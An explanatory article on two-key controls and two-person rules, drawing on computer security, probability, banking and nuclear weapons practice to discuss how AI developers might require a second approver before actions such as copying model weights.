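# Separation of privilege and two-person rules in high-stakes AI decisions

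## The two-key principle and how it differs from least privilege, separation of duties and dual control

Separation of privilege is a computer security principle that requires two keys for a protected action, which different parties can hold. Banks were renting out boxes with two-key locks more than a century ago, nuclear forces apply the principle to weapons, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now have to decide which of their own actions need it. The protection depends on the second party judging independently of the first, which is hard to arrange when the two share training, information or incentives.

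An engineer at an AI company asks to copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, to another machine. Whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. If the engineer's own permission is enough, the system checks her identity, finds her name on a list and starts the copy. It would also start the copy if she had typed the wrong destination, if a thief were using her account, or if a competitor were paying her.

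Now suppose a colleague must approve. The system shows the colleague who is asking, why, and where the files will go, and copies nothing until the colleague also consents. A thief with one stolen account can only create a pending request. The engineer in a competitor's pay has to recruit or fool somebody, and either attempt may give her away. The colleague may also notice the mistyped destination, but a colleague who approves every request within seconds adds only a short delay and a second name in the log.

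### Where the principle comes from

The name comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial by two MIT computer scientists that the *Proceedings of the IEEE* published in September 1975. In a draft circulated the previous October, which stated the principle in almost the same way, Saltzer and Schroeder (1974) wrote that, where feasible, a mechanism with two keys is "more robust and flexible" than one that opens to a single key. They credited Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this applied to computers. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and the defense system that fires a nuclear weapon only if two people both give the correct command.

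Their reason is that once the lock closes, the two keys can be kept in different places and distinct programs, organizations or individuals can be made responsible for them, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to expose the information. This claim covers only single failures. The benefit also depends on somebody giving the second key to somebody else, since the lock permits this separation but does not carry it out.

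Saltzer's earlier list of design principles did not include separation of privilege. *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (Saltzer, 1974), a July 1974 paper on an early time-sharing system, listed five principles, with least privilege fourth. By October the list had grown to eight, with separation of privilege fifth. In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) found that the idea survived under many phrasings, including "segregation of duties". According to Smith, a 2009 textbook that Saltzer co-wrote kept six of the eight principles and reworded a seventh, leaving separation of privilege as the only one without a successor in the book.

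The mention of programs as key holders is relevant to AI agents, which are AI models that take actions through tools, such as running code or moving money. When an agent proposes an action, a program already holds the first key, and someone must decide whether a person or another program should hold the second.

### The neighbouring terms

Security rulebooks use several related terms, and a rule for the weights can satisfy one of them while violating another.

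| Term | Meaning | A rule for the weights that satisfies it | What the same rule violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Each person or program gets only the access its job needs | Only the six engineers who run the model can copy the weights, each on their own | Separation of privilege: any one of the six can take a copy |
| Separation of duties | Dividing the steps of one process among people so that no one can complete and conceal a fraud or error alone | One engineer makes the copy; another team, which cannot copy, keeps and reads the log | Dual control: the copying itself takes one person |
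| Dual control | Two people must act together to perform a single step | Any two of the company's 2,000 employees can release a copy together | Least privilege: almost none of them need the weights |
| Split knowledge | Dividing a secret so that no holder knows enough to use it alone | Two officers each hold part of the key that decrypts the weights; one engineer then looks after the decrypted files | Two-person rule: that engineer can reach the weights alone |
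| Two-person rule | An operating rule that forbids one person to act, or to be alone, within reach of a protected thing | Nobody enters the server room without a colleague, though either can type the copy command | Dual control: the machine accepts the command from one person |

Least privilege reduces the number of people who can act, which limits the damage from an accident or error, while separation of privilege raises the number who have to act together. *Security and Privacy Controls*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies least privilege to programs as well as people. The two principles work best in combination. If six engineers are authorized and only one key is needed, any of the six could steal a model's weights alone. If two keys are needed, a theft requires one of 15 possible pairs. Giving all 2,000 employees the same two-key access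 raises the number of pairs to 1,999,000. Worse, a dishonest requester can then search among 1,999 colleagues for one who approves requests without reading them.

Separation of duties spreads a process over time and across departments. Anderson (2020), in *Banking and Bookkeeping*, a textbook chapter on financial controls, gives corporate purchasing as the classic case. A manager decides to buy, a clerk raises the order, a storekeeper records the delivery, an accounts clerk matches the invoice against both records, and the accounts manager signs the cheque. He thinks such arrangements often matter more than a shared approval, because they divide know-how as well as access. But they rely on detection and recovery, and where detection comes late and recovery is difficult, he recommends extra effort on prevention, perhaps by dual control. Stolen model weights fit that description well, because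 a log may reveal the theft the next morning, but by then the thief can have made any number of copies.

These terms vary across fields. Anderson treats dual control as one way of achieving separation of duty and gives "multi-party authorisation" as another name for it. NIST lists "dual authorization" and "two-person control" as synonyms. It helps to reserve "multi-party authorization" for cases where a computer system enforces the approval, and to use "second approver" for the person, program or AI model whose approval the system requires. When a company promises "separation of duties", readers can ask which specific action its system will not perform for one person acting alone.

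Split knowledge has a loose and a strict sense. In the loose sense, which is one of the definitions in NIST's *split knowledge* entry, nobody knows the whole secret. Cutting an eight-letter password in half would meet this definition. Each holder then has only four letters left to guess, which leaves 26⁴ or 456,976 possibilities instead of about 209 billion. A computer that tries a million a second would finish in under half a second. In the strict sense, each share gives no knowledge of the secret. For example, to share the digit 7, one officer could get a random digit, such as 4, and the other would get the difference, 3. The two shares add up to 7 (dropping any tens), but the officer who holds the 3 still has no reason to think any digit from 0 to 9 is more likely than another.

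Adi Shamir published a general version in 1979, in which any *k* of *n* holders can rebuild the secret and any *k* − 1 of them learn nothing about it. For *k* = 2, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one other point on the line. Two holders can combine their points to find the line and therefore the secret, but a single point is consistent with every possible height.

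In the glossary to the published tutorial, Saltzer and Schroeder defined a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which allows for human judgment about whether the access is needed. A form that makes the engineer type her reason for wanting the weights is a prescript. It may make her think twice, and it leaves a record. It resembles a second key but isn't one, because she fills it in alone.

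### Two keys in one person's hands

An engineer who types a password and then touches a security key, a small device that proves her identity to the computer, has used two keys. Saltzer and Schroeder applied their principle to any situation in which two or more conditions must hold before access, so her login fits the wording. It stops a thief who has learned only her password, but it can't stop the engineer herself from stealing the weights, because she holds both keys. Protecting the weights from her requires that someone else hold one of the keys.

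*Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written at Sandia National Laboratories, cites a 1904 committee of the American Bankers' Association that complained of vault attendants "handling both keys" to a customer's box, sometimes with the customer out of sight. The lock still required two keys, but one person was using both. The committee blamed overly courteous staff and lazy customers.

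One person can also gain control of both keys, even if they start out apart. In 1855 a British railway carried gold worth £12,000 from London towards Paris in safes with two locks each. By Pedersen's reading, it kept one key in London and the other at the port of Folkestone while the train ran. The thief, Edward Ager, got a wax impression of one key from a railway employee and made the other impression himself from a key in an unlocked cupboard. Anderson describes a modern equivalent, in which a system administrator might create two fictitious users who together authorize a large payment.

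### What a second key needs in order to work

A second key protects the weights only if nobody can bypass it, a different party holds it, that party has information of its own, and that party can refuse without penalty. Any one of these conditions can fail even when the other three are met.

If someone can bypass the second key, the approver's diligence makes no difference. In 2005 the Shostack + Friends Blog, in *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*, nominated separation of privilege as the most ignored of the eight principles, because every major operating system still had an all-powerful administrator account. Seven years later Smith listed it among the principles that still thrive. Smith drew largely on textbooks and training standards, where the idea still appears, while the blog looked at actual machines, where an administrator who can read the disk can avoid the approval screen.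 Anderson gives banking examples of the same gap. Some software enforces the separation only in the user interface, so technical staff can edit the underlying records directly. Californian banks began ignoring customers' two-signature requirements after installing new cheque-processing equipment. Standing access, meaning permission that stays in force without a new request for each use, has a similar effect, because an engineer with standing permission to copy a model's weights can do so without asking a colleague.

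Whether a different party really holds the key is partly a technical question. Anderson points out that taking over two clerks' computers is easier than corrupting two clerks, especially when the machines have the same configuration and are missing the same updates. An intruder who controls both computers can supply both approvals, even if the clerks are honest and have separate accounts.

NIST's definition of *dual authorization* reflects the need for separate information. It requires at least two authorized persons, "each capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized security procedures". A colleague who sees only a request number and an "Approve" button doesn't meet that definition, because they can't tell whether the procedure is correct. The computer scientists Potter, Bellovin and Nieh built a much more demanding system, which Pedersen describes, called ISE-T (for "I See Everything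 Twice"). It clones the machine so that two administrators can work separately, and a change takes effect only if both make it. They asked test users to plant a back door, a hidden way into the system, without specifying what kind. No two users planted the same one, so the system detected every attempt.

The test favored the design because the saboteurs had not coordinated beforehand, and two who had would have got through. Still, it illustrates a useful distinction between independent and primed checks. Redoing the work comes close to an independent double-check, in which the second person has not seen the first answer. Reading a colleague's request and agreeing to it is a primed check, because the second person sees the answer before checking it.

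Of the conditions, freedom to refuse is the hardest to secure through engineering. Pedersen quotes James Madison, who argued in 1788 that officials who share divided power need both the "constitutional means and personal motives" to resist one another. A second approver has the means if her refusal actually stops the weights from being copied, but her motives depend on who is asking. She may be refusing her own manager in the week of a product launch, and Anderson lists authoritarian managers and helpful subordinates among the people who get round controls so that work can go on. He also cites a survey of 230 frauds at US companies. Before a 2002 reform, employees exposed 19% of the cases, the largest share of any group he lists, and many lost their jobs. Reporting a fraud is a bigger step than declining an approval, but an approver who has seen a colleague lose a job for reporting one will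 probably remember it.

### Error, one bad actor, and collusion

How much each condition matters depends on what the second key is meant to prevent. For honest errors, such as the mistyped destination, the approver's information matters most, because nobody is trying to evade the check. She has to know where the files should go or be able to find out. If she learned the address from the same wrong document as the engineer, she will approve the mistake.

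A single bad actor is a harder case. This may be an outsider with a stolen account or an insider who misuses legitimate access, by choice or under pressure. Either can try to bypass the second key or deceive its holder. Deception can succeed even when the approver is honest, because she consents to a false description of the action. Saltzer and Schroeder counted a single deception among the failures that two keys withstand, which is true as long as the same lie does not fool both key holders. The protection is much weaker when the requester writes the only description the approver will read.

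The original claim covers only a single breach of trust, so it does not cover collusion, which involves two. Even when all four conditions hold, two people who agree to copy the weights can still do so. NIST advises organizations to consider rotating approval duties, so that people who want to collude cannot count on being paired. Two people can also be forced to act together. In December 2004, kidnappers seized the families of two officials at the Northern Bank in Belfast who both had keys to the vault. Pedersen recounts that the officials worked until closing time the next day and then let in the robbers, who took £26.5 million.

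Requiring more keys makes collusion and coercion harder. Pedersen illustrates Shamir's scheme with a secret split into twenty shares, any eight of which can recover it. A conspiracy would therefore need eight members, but an urgent, legitimate use would also need eight people. Even when only two approvers are required, NIST tells organizations to weigh the risk of delay where public or environmental safety calls for an immediate response.

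## What probability theory says about a second approval

Two approvers who each miss one bad request in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other. Colleagues who trained together, or who read the same description of a request, tend to miss the same things, so the second approval adds much less protection.

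Who counts as a check depends on the threat. A two-key rule provides two checks against an engineer mistyping a destination, because she and her colleague can each catch the mistake. If she is stealing the model weights, only her colleague is a check, so getting two checks against a dishonest requester requires three people.

### The chance that both approvers miss

Suppose each approver misses a bad request with probability *p*. Give an approver a score of 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Each score then has an average of *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The product of the two scores is 1 only when both approvers miss, so the chance of a double miss is the average of that product, which equals *p*² plus the covariance of the scores. The error correlation *r* is the covariance divided by the variance. It is 0 when one approver's misses are no guide to the other's, and 1 when both miss exactly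 the same requests. Substituting gives:

Chance that both miss = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.10, the probability that both approvers let a bad request through is 1% at *r* = 0, 3.7% at *r* = 0.3 and 6.4% at *r* = 0.6. Out of 1,000 bad requests, a single approver would let through 100, two independent approvers 10, and two approvers with a correlation of 0.6 would let through 64. At that correlation, an approver who catches 90% of all bad requests catches only 36% of those her colleague misses.

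Statisticians sometimes convert the correlation *r* between approvers into an effective number of approvals, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). The average score of *n* correlated approvers varies as much as the average score of that effective number of independent ones. Two approvers count as 1.54 at *r* = 0.3 and as 1.25 at *r* = 0.6. At 0.6, even a thousand approvers count as fewer than 1.67. The formula suits a panel that averages its scores, but it doesn't give the chance that everyone misses. If two approvers each miss 10% of the time and *r* = 0.6, raising 0.10 to the power 1.25 gives 5.6%, but the true chance that both miss is 6.4%.

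### Why approvers who never meet still fail together

People's errors can be correlated even when they work entirely apart. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum about software for critical jobs such as flight control. They studied a method in which several programmers write the same program separately and the computer takes the majority answer.

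Some inputs cause many programmers' programs to fail and others cause no failures, so Eckhardt and Lee considered, for each input, the share of all programmers whose program would fail on it. For approvals, the equivalent is the share of potential approvers who would miss a given request. If you pick two approvers at random, they err independently on that request, so the chance that both miss it is the square of that share. Averaged over all requests, this chance equals the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate across requests. The variance is zero only if every request is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

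If each approver misses 2% of easy requests, which make up nine in ten, and 82% of hard ones, each has an average miss rate of 10%. Multiplying the averages predicts that both will miss 1% of requests. But if their misses are independent within each group, both miss 0.04% of the easy requests and 67.24% of the hard ones, or 6.76% overall, nearly seven times the prediction. The correlation between their misses is *r* = 0.64, even though the two approvers may have trained separately and never discussed a case.

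Eckhardt and Lee had little data on real programs, so they made up distributions that seemed plausible. In one of them, about 99% of inputs caused no failures, and no input caused more than a tenth of the programs to fail. A majority vote among five programs cut the failure rate about a hundredfold, but would have cut it more than 100,000-fold if the programs had failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 programs, instead of the five needed under independence.

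They also doubted that a single correlation could capture how errors coincide, and an example with three approvers supports them. Suppose each approver misses 10% of bad requests, and the errors of each pair have a correlation of 0.3. If 27% of bad requests are tricky, and each approver independently misses 37% of those and none of the rest, all three miss 1.4% of bad requests. If instead they apply the same checklist and give the same answer on 30% of bad requests, and judge the others independently, all three miss 3.1%, more than twice as many, even though each approver's miss rate and the correlation are unchanged.

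### Choosing approvers with different weaknesses

*Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems* (Popov and Strigini, 1998) points out that these results describe the average over randomly chosen pairs. A company, however, can choose its pairs. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the model to programs that different teams write by deliberately different methods, and shows that using different methods lowers the chance of several programs failing at once.

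Approvers that use different methods have different patterns of hard cases. The chance that both miss a bad request is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance between the two patterns, which, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose each approver misses 82% of one tenth of bad requests and 2% of the rest, but their hard tenths do not overlap. Each approver misses 10% on its own, but both miss only 0.36%, compared with the 1% that independence would give. Two copies of one AI model would probably find the same requests hard, and experimenters can measure how far different models share their errors.

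These averages weight each request by how often it turns up. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that inputs arrive at random with fixed frequencies, which is reasonable for mistyped addresses but not for thieves, who choose what to submit. A thief who knows which requests are hard will submit only those. Against the matched pair, who find the same tenth of requests hard, he succeeds 67% of the time, although the average double-miss rate is 6.76%. Against the contrasting pair, his best request succeeds 1.64% of the time (0.82 × 0.02). Replacing the matched pair with the contrasting pair therefore reduces the average risk about 19-fold and the risk from this thief about 41-fold.

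Even 1.64% is too high if a refusal has no consequences for the thief. If the attempts were independent, 42 of them would give him a better than even chance of success. So a company needs to treat a refused request for the weights as a possible attack and investigate it, rather than letting the requester reword it until somebody agrees.

### The cost in wrongful refusals

A second approver also refuses some good requests. The table assumes that each approver wrongly refuses 5% of good requests, independently of the others, and misses 10% of bad ones. The last column uses the example in which every approver finds the same tenth of requests hard.

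| Rule | Good requests refused | Bad requests approved, independent errors | Bad requests approved, shared hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Two of two must approve | 9.75% | 1% | 6.76% |
| Two of three must approve | 0.73% | 2.8% | 9.25% |

If approvers' errors are independent, two-of-three approval lets through fewer bad requests and blocks fewer good ones than a single approver. Most of the security benefit disappears when approvers find the same cases hard. Two-of-three approval is a majority vote, and Eckhardt and Lee found that majorities do badly on any case that more than half of voters would get wrong. On the hard tenth of requests, a single approver misses 82% of bad requests and a two-of-three vote misses 91%. Requiring approval from both of two approvers can't increase the miss rate above that of a single approver, as long as their individual miss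 rates stay the same, because either of them can stop the request.

Whether the extra refusals are worth it depends on how rare bad requests are and how much damage they do. If a company receives 10,000 good requests and 10 bad ones a year, moving from one approver to two-of-two adds 475 wrongful refusals a year. It also stops about nine more bad actions per decade if errors are independent, or about three if they follow the hard-case pattern. The second approval could still be worthwhile when the bad action is the theft of a model's weights, but it probably isn't for routine file access.

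Correlation also makes the process feel smoother. If the two approvers' wrongful refusals have a correlation of 0.6, two-of-two approval blocks 6.9% of good requests, compared with 9.75% if the refusals were independent. Managers may welcome a pair who rarely disagree, but they would also see little disagreement if the second approver added nothing.

### Sagan's argument that more checkers can mean less safety

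The calculations so far assume that an approver works just as carefully when somebody else is checking too. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, challenged that assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts were urging Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan argued that adding guards could make the sites less secure, and he described three ways this might happen.

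An added component can fail in a way that disables all the others. In an extract reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, Sagan assumes that 40% of aircraft engine failures also disable the other engines, for instance by starting a fire. If each engine fails on one flight in 1,000, a plane with one engine is lost on 10 flights in 10,000, a plane with two on 8, and a plane with three on 12. Sagan noted that Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for the 777.

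Adding a guard can also add a threat, because the guard may be a thief. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. An added approver poses the same danger only if the job includes access to what is being protected. Someone who can read and refuse requests but can't open the protected files adds a check without becoming another person who could steal them alone.

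Sagan's second mechanism is "social shirking", in which people put in less effort because they expect others to make up for it. If one checker working alone misses 10% of errors, two independent checkers do worse than one once each misses more than about 31.6%, the square root of 0.10. That is roughly triple the original miss rate, but the threshold falls to 22% if the checkers' misses have a correlation of 0.3, and to just over 15% at 0.6. So if two approvers tend to miss the same things, a small drop in effort by each can leave the company less safe than it would be with one approver working alone. Hospitals have some of the data on how much people actually relax.

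The remaining mechanism is overcompensation, where people take bigger risks because they trust the backup. Sagan's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986. A joint in its booster rocket had two rubber seals, the second in case the first leaked. Engineers at the booster's manufacturer worried about launching in the cold, and four senior managers there at first backed a delay. The managers changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second seal, but the cold had stiffened both seals. An engineer who types an address carelessly because a colleague will check it makes the same mistake on a smaller scale.

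Don Norman, a design researcher, endorsed the argument in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). He cited NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people had reviewed before it crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down. Norman suspected that the number of reviewers was part of the reason, though reviewers who all worked from the same wrong drawing would also have missed the fault. He added that dedicated workers prop open locked doors that get in the way of their jobs. Every wrongful refusal gives such workers another reason to look for a workaround.

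### The replies to Sagan

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, accepted that guards affect one another but questioned how strongly. His *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) examined Sagan's illustration of shirking, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. With six guards, each is 0% effective. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level. The force then peaks at about 92% effectiveness with five guards and declines only slowly after that. With a 5% reduction, it climbs to nearly 100% and stays there. No public data showed which assumption was right, and Bunn proposed collecting some from exercises with mock attackers.

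Sagan's own numbers support two-person rules more than his conclusion suggests. If the guards' chances of failure multiply, as they do in Bunn's curves, two guards who are each 60% effective stop 84% of attacks, compared with 75% for one guard. Three guards do slightly worse than two, and five do much worse than one. The illustration is therefore a stronger argument against requiring many signatures than against requiring a second. Bunn also observed that a larger force can include enough people to run a two-person rule.

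Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three mechanisms. Shirking alone wasted effort but did not reduce security, while infiltration by traitors did reduce it when hiring outpaced managers' ability to supervise. The finding about shirking depends on the simulation's assumptions that a guard's effectiveness never falls below 55% of normal and that the guards' strength adds up, so twice as many guards always have at least 1.1 times the strength. It doesn't carry over to approvals, because catching errors does not add up this way. If two approvers who would each catch 90% of bad requests alone drop to 55% of that, each catches 49.5%, and together they miss about 25%, compared with 10% for one attentive approver.

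Yellman thought that Sagan had overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy (*Redundancy in Designs*, 2006). He used service records for jet engines on large airliners to separate related failures into those where one failure causes another and those where an outside cause produces both. The distinction is useful for approvals because the remedies differ. If one approver says yes because she saw that another already had, hiding the earlier answer helps. If both rely on the same false document, hiding answers doesn't help, and one of them needs another source.

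The dispute remained largely theoretical. At a 2017 panel, Sagan recalled that the exchange had made him and Bunn realize how little good empirical work on insider threats existed, according to a transcript from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC, 2017).

### When the requester pays the approver

The correlation formula doesn't describe collusion well, because the two people coordinate on purpose. If a requester bribes the approver, their correlation on that request is 1, even if their judgments were independent before. Economists instead analyze collusion by looking at what each party stands to gain.

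The standard model comes from Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, circulated in 1985 and published in a journal in 1986. An owner employs a worker and a supervisor. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of how productive the worker is, and can hide the proof but not forge it. The worker gains if the owner doesn't see the proof, so he may bribe the supervisor to hide it. The owner can prevent the deal by paying the supervisor at least as much for producing the proof as the worker would pay to hide it. Tirole concluded that such coalitions can considerably reduce supervision and communication within an organization.

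For model weights, the sums may be too large for rewards to work. Suppose a buyer offers an engineer $10 million for a copy, and she and her approver each face a 20% chance of losing $5 million in earnings and fines. Each has an expected loss of $1 million, so any bribe to the approver between $1 million and $9 million leaves both better off. To prevent this through pay alone, the company would have to offer approvers about $8 million for reporting an approach, which would tempt people to stage one. Making detection more likely costs less, as does assigning approvers at random. If one colleague in 100 would take the money, a randomly assigned approver is corrupt 1% of the time, while a requester free to choose among 100 colleagues has a 63% chance that at least one is willing.

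An approver can also take a bribe not to review a request. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to let the worker pay the supervisor in advance to stop monitoring. This kind of bribery is harder to prove than a lie about the results, because an approver who was paid not to read a request leaves the same log entry as one who was too busy to read it.

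### A lock that mathematics enforces

Strict split knowledge, which cryptographers call secret sharing, can make the two-key requirement very hard to bypass. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's scheme replaces each scientist's keys with one number.

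For a two-of-three version of his straight-line method, suppose the secret is 7 and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 11. With a randomly chosen slope of, say, 5, the three shares are the remainders of 7 + 5, 7 + 10 and 7 + 15, which are 1, 6 and 0. The holders of the first two shares see a rise from 1 to 6, so they know the slope is 5. They subtract 5 from the first share to get −4, then add 11 to recover 7. The first share alone is consistent with every possible secret from 0 to 10, each with exactly one slope. Requiring *k* holders instead of two means replacing the straight line with a curve of degree *k* − 1.

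Shamir's example was a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive has a card with one share of the signature key, and the signing device needs any three cards to rebuild the key, which it later destroys. A dishonest executive therefore needs two accomplices to forge a signature. Shamir warned that requiring everybody's consent gives each member a veto that "can paralyze the activities of the group". Requiring only *k* of the *n* members to consent can reduce that risk. If each holder is unreachable 10% of the time, independently of the others, a two-of-two rule blocks action 19% of the time and a two-of-three rule 2.8%. The company can also issue new shares of the same key, so that a thief can't combine a share stolen this year with one stolen last year.

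Shamir's scheme enforces whatever rule the company chooses, including a bad one. Shamir suggested giving a company's president three shares so that she could sign alone. If the shares protected model weights, an attacker would then need to compromise only the president, who is a very attractive target. The scheme also can't ensure that different people hold the shares, or that they read a request before inserting their cards. Once two holders have rebuilt a decryption key on a computer, the scheme can't stop whoever controls that computer from copying the key or the decrypted weights.

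## What nuclear and banking rules require of two people

A lock cannot make two key holders read what they approve, so the US military and banks also write rules for the key holders themselves. The military publishes many of its rules in enough detail to show which ones the equipment enforces and which ones depend on the crews to follow them.

### Who counts as a second person

The main U.S. Air Force rulebook is *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), where "surety" covers safety, security and control. Its two-person rule, called the two-person concept, applies to nuclear weapons and certain critical components. A team needs at least two people who have passed a reliability screening, finished the required training and been assigned to the task. Each must also be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure".

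That last condition excludes people who are merely present. A cook beside a technician couldn't tell whether she was replacing a part or disabling a safety device, so the two don't make a team. If the cook has a reason to be there, two qualified people must escort him. Team members who see something wrong must take immediate steps to stop it and then report it.

Some qualified people still can't be paired. Two people with only interim certification can't form a team, and the guard who controls the entrance can't be the second person for someone inside. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) also bars from two-person teams anyone with access to "Sigma 14" information, which covers ways to bypass a weapon's protections and detonate it without authorization. The instruction gives no reason, but someone with that knowledge could presumably do harm that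 an ordinary partner wouldn't recognize.

A no-lone zone is an area where the two-person rule applies because it contains a weapon, a weapon system or a critical component. People must report a violation if someone alone in the zone had enough time and was close enough to tamper, even if they touched nothing. A technician who is briefly out of sight behind equipment hasn't broken the rule if he couldn't have reached anything important from there. For an unattended vault holding critical components, one approved method is to put two padlocks on every entrance so that no one person can open both.

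The U.S. Air Force protects its most sensitive codes with split knowledge, which it defines as keeping the complete information from any two-person team as well as from any individual. An ordinary two-person rule doesn't protect against two dishonest people working together, but split knowledge prevents even a dishonest team of couriers or installers from assembling what it would need to launch a missile.

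### Screening the people

The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) describes how commanders decide whom to trust. Candidates agree to let officials review their medical, mental health, police, employment and credit records. Military members of the program take a drug test every calendar year, and commanders hear immediately if a doctor prescribes a drug that could impair someone's judgment. People in certain command-and-control posts also face random polygraph tests, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025).

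Members must report anything that might affect their own reliability or a colleague's. That is a lot to ask of people who work together in small teams, so to make reporting easier, the manual treats removal from the program as neither a punishment nor grounds for discipline. A commander can also suspend someone temporarily, for instance during a course of medication, without starting decertification.

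Screening makes it less likely that either partner is dishonest or unwell, but it does much less to make their judgments independent. Everybody takes the same training, repeats it every 15 months and has to score at least 80% on a closed-book test drawn from an approved bank of questions. A gap in the training would therefore affect both members of a team. At a few points, the rules require a check by people who did not do the original work. Before a simulated launch test, for example, a team that did not prepare the missile site must inspect it.

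### A Minuteman launch order, step by step

The Minuteman III is the US land-based intercontinental missile. Two officers at a time staff each underground launch centre, and the five centres in a squadron share control of 50 missiles. The table shows what happens to an order from the time it reaches one centre.

| Step | What happens | What hardware enforces | What rests on discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
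| Receipt | A coded order arrives from higher command | Encryption makes a false order hard to insert | The officers decode it correctly |
| Authentication | Both officers check the order against codes from a sealed container | Locks and seals make early access difficult or visible | Both of them really do the check |
| Enabling | The crew enters unlock values and sends a command that readies the missiles | The missiles don't respond to wrong values | Nobody has collected the values beforehand |
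| Launch command | Both officers turn their keys | The keys are too far apart for one person | Neither turns a key just because the other has |
| Second vote | Another launch centre sends its own launch command | A single centre's vote only starts a timer | Other crews notice a vote that shouldn't be there and cancel it |

The separated keys are the best-known part of the nuclear two-person rule. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, a short online primer, describes them as too far apart for one person to reach both in the time allowed. This arrangement proves that two people acted, but not that both checked the order. An officer who trusts her commander's reading of the codes turns her key just as effectively as one who read them herself.

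The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) require both officers to authenticate. They let one officer sleep on duty as long as the authentication codes are locked away, the seals are intact and the blast door is secured. Otherwise, both must be awake and able to detect an unauthorized act. Two-person teams inspect the seals at every change of crew, and at least every 24 hours.

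Unlike the second key, the second vote is assumed if no other centre objects in time. If two centres send the launch command, the missiles launch. If only one does, a timer starts, and the missiles launch when it runs out unless another centre cancels the command. The U.S. Air Force sets the timer to at least 30 minutes to give other crews time to recognize the lone command and cancel it. The rule probably exists because a war might destroy every centre but one, and a strict two-vote requirement would then prevent the surviving centre from carrying out a valid order. The risk is that two officers with valid unlock values could launch on their own if every other crew failed to react before the timer ran out.

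For that reason the rules protect the ability to cancel a launch. At least two centres must be able to monitor each missile and block its launch. If only one can, its launch panel normally has only the code for blocking a launch, so the isolated crew can stop missiles but not fire them. In wartime, commanders may restore the centre's launch codes, but they must then put two full crews there, and both crews must authenticate an order. The rule keeps the number of people at four, but they are all in one room instead of split between two places. This makes them easier to capture together, and they may talk each other into the same mistake.

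### Permissive action links

A permissive action link (PAL) is a device that prevents anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon until the correct code is entered. The troops who guard the weapon don't have the code. Higher command holds it and releases it along with an order to use the weapon. A PAL therefore separates possession of the weapon from permission to use it. The United States began fitting PALs in the early 1960s, when it had many weapons at allied bases in Europe and worried that an ally, a rogue officer or a thief might take one.

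The strength of a code lock depends on how many guesses it allows. A six-digit code has a million possibilities, and a patient thief could try them all if the lock allowed unlimited attempts. If the lock disables the weapon after ten wrong codes, his chance of success is one in 100,000. Later American PALs had this kind of lockout.

Two guards who agree to steal a bomb satisfy the two-person rule, but a PAL still stops them from arming it. The PAL does not protect against a bad order from someone who is entitled to release the code.

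### The president decides alone

None of these controls applies to the president's decision to launch. The Department of Defense calls the president "the sole authority for the employment of U.S. nuclear weapons". Its safety standards forbid a deliberate launch except under emergency war orders or the direction of competent authority, so a launch the president orders doesn't violate them.

According to the Congressional Research Service, in a crisis the president would confer with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other commanders, who would explain the threat and the options. To order a launch, the president would identify himself to the Pentagon with codes from a card he carries. He doesn't need the agreement of anyone he consults. General Mark Milley, then the chairman, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" but not in the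 chain of command for a launch. His role was to help authenticate the order and make sure the president was fully informed.

At every level below the president, the second person confirms that the order is authentic, and nobody is responsible for judging whether it is wise. Officers are bound to follow only legal orders, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and changes to the order more often than to refusal. A launch crew is even less able to object, because it sees a valid code and knows little about the reasons behind it.

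This arrangement dates from the start of the nuclear age. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces the first formal statement to a 1948 National Security Council document and says the power rests largely on policy tradition. The Congressional Research Service instead calls it inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The disagreement matters for reform because Congress could change a tradition more easily than a constitutional power.

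### Should a second official have to agree?

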